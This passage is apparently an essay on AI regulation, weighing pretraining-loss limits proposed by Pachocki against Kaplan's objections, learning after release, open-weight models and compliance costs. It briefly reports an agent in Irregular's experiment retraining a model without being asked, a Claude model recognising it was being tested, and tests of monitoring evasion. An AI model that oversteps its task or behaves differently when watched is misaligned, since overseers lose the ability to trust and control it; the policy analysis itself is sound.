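Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, so progress on loss should give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. He expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on its own test data. He proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

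The first limit could come up quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model from November has a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four.

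Companies can't compare their per-token losses directly. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, as Davidmanheim points out, and this lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80 each, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token and the one that splits it into 160 has a loss of 0.50. An outside body could fix this by testing every model on the same text and dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters.

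### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Kaplan compared the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 gives the figures:

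| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also expects developers to distort the measure. A company could make its loss look worse by changing how it ends pretraining, without weakening the finished product. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch a trick this crude but might struggle with subtler ones.

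He still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. Among four recent Claude models, the larger ones showed less misaligned behaviour in automated audits, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges, because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

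### Whether loss would register learning after release

Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning applies even more strongly to systems that learn in use. Developers measure pretraining loss before a model has any contact with users. A finished product that later takes notes still has the same base model, and therefore the same loss. If its weights change in response to programmers' reactions, as Composer's do, that is a form of reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't cover.

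A developer could measure the loss again after each update, but the result might be misleading. An assistant that practised hacking and forgot some of its general knowledge would get worse at predicting ordinary text, so its loss would rise while it became more dangerous.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much capability can grow when loss doesn't change. Among open-weight reasoning models with equally good base models, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure this would hold for the leading companies' models, and the paper compares successive models rather than one model learning in use. Still, the result suggests that developers can add a lot of capability after pretraining.

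A loss limit could still serve the purpose Pachocki proposed it for. Larsen and colleagues think it would help slow frontier AI development even though it is incomplete, and Pachocki himself lists advances outside pretraining as a weakness. The limit could help determine when companies train a more powerful base model, but not when to retest the weak coding assistant.

Kaplan would add a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent evaluators inside the companies. The capability score and the evasion tests could detect learning after release, but only if the evaluators repeated them on the version people were using.

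### Calling learning something else

Companies will also adapt to any rule that makes learning expensive. If the rule covers only changes to the weights, a developer can store what the model learns in notes and call it personalisation. If the rule exempts new versions, a developer can retrain its model every few hours and give each result a new version number. A company could also sell a frozen model with a tool that lets the customer's own agent retrain it, as the agent in Irregular's experiment did without being asked.

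Regulators could define learning by its effects, so that a product's classification wouldn't depend on what its maker calls it. An inspector could compare matched copies of the product, as Gong and colleagues suggest. If a month of typical use changes a copy's answers by more than chance would explain, the product counts as learning.

Measured-change rules also have a loophole for gradual change. Suppose a rule allows a change of 5 points, and an assistant's hacking score rises by 2 points a day. A developer who compares each day's version with the previous day's will never exceed the limit, even though the score rises by 60 points in a month. Developers should therefore compare each version with the last one that had a full evaluation.

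Companies can evade capability thresholds too, by testing a model without the tools and practice that would bring out its abilities. This evasion at least leaves evidence, because an outsider who tests the product properly can get a higher score.

### Models that anyone can train further

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a problem for all three triggers. Once the weights are public, the developer can't see how people are changing its model, so it can't apply a drift bound or send out a correction. A learning-autonomy rule would also be hard to apply, because anyone who downloads the model might turn it into a self-training agent.

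In the condition *r* × *T* < *m*, *T* is the time until the developer next assesses the system and can still act on the result. Once the developer releases open weights, it can no longer act on an assessment, so *T* is infinite. It therefore has one opportunity to test the model, before release, and has to consider how far other people could improve it afterwards. The capability position offers the best method for this, which is to train the model further on dangerous tasks before deciding whether to release it.

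Rules for people who modify open models catch only the biggest changes. According to Mills, anyone in the EU who substantially modifies a system into a high-risk use takes on the duties of its provider. For general-purpose models, the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating someone as a new provider if their changes take more than a third as much computing power as the original training. For a model at the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, that cutoff is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The Princeton researchers who improved a hacking agent used the equivalent of eight hours on one H100 chip, which is at most 2.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the cutoff.

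A lower limit would not help much, since it would cover thousands of hobbyists and students whom no regulator could supervise. Publishing the weights is a decision by one identifiable company, so a rule is much easier to enforce at that point.

### Who pays, and what people lose

A learning trigger would put more of its cost on small developers than a capability trigger would. Many small companies sell spam filters, fraud detectors and recommendation systems that learn every day, while few companies can build a model that comes near a weapons threshold.

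Checking updates can be expensive even for an ordinary system. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in added compliance costs per system for certain high-risk systems. If a provider updated one of these systems daily and each check cost a tenth of the lower figure, it would pay about €870,000 a year. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that the 2026 amendments simplify some duties for smaller organisations. California's law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

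Exempting small companies makes sense for paperwork but is risky for a learning trigger, because a small company could afford the Mendel Gödel Machine's 40-hour run. Exempting systems by what they can affect would be better. A spam filter that learns for years will still only sort email, and its developer shouldn't have to show that the filter can't make weapons.

People would also lose some of the benefits of learning. A fraud detector that can't adapt gets worse as criminals change their methods, and an assistant that can't retain its user's corrections will repeat its mistakes. Some of these losses would affect safety, because a rule that made each update slow or expensive would leave known faults, such as Composer's broken tool calls, unfixed for longer.

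The size of these losses depends on what the trigger requires. A ban on learning after release would eliminate all the benefits. A requirement to test updates in daily batches would delay them by a few hours for most users, and developers would have to pay for the tests. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how policymakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California has responded by making companies disclose more evidence about risks first. A comparable first step for learning systems would be to require developers to report which of their products keep learning, where they store the results, and how often they test them. This would cost little, and regulators would learn how many products a stricter trigger would cover before imposing one.
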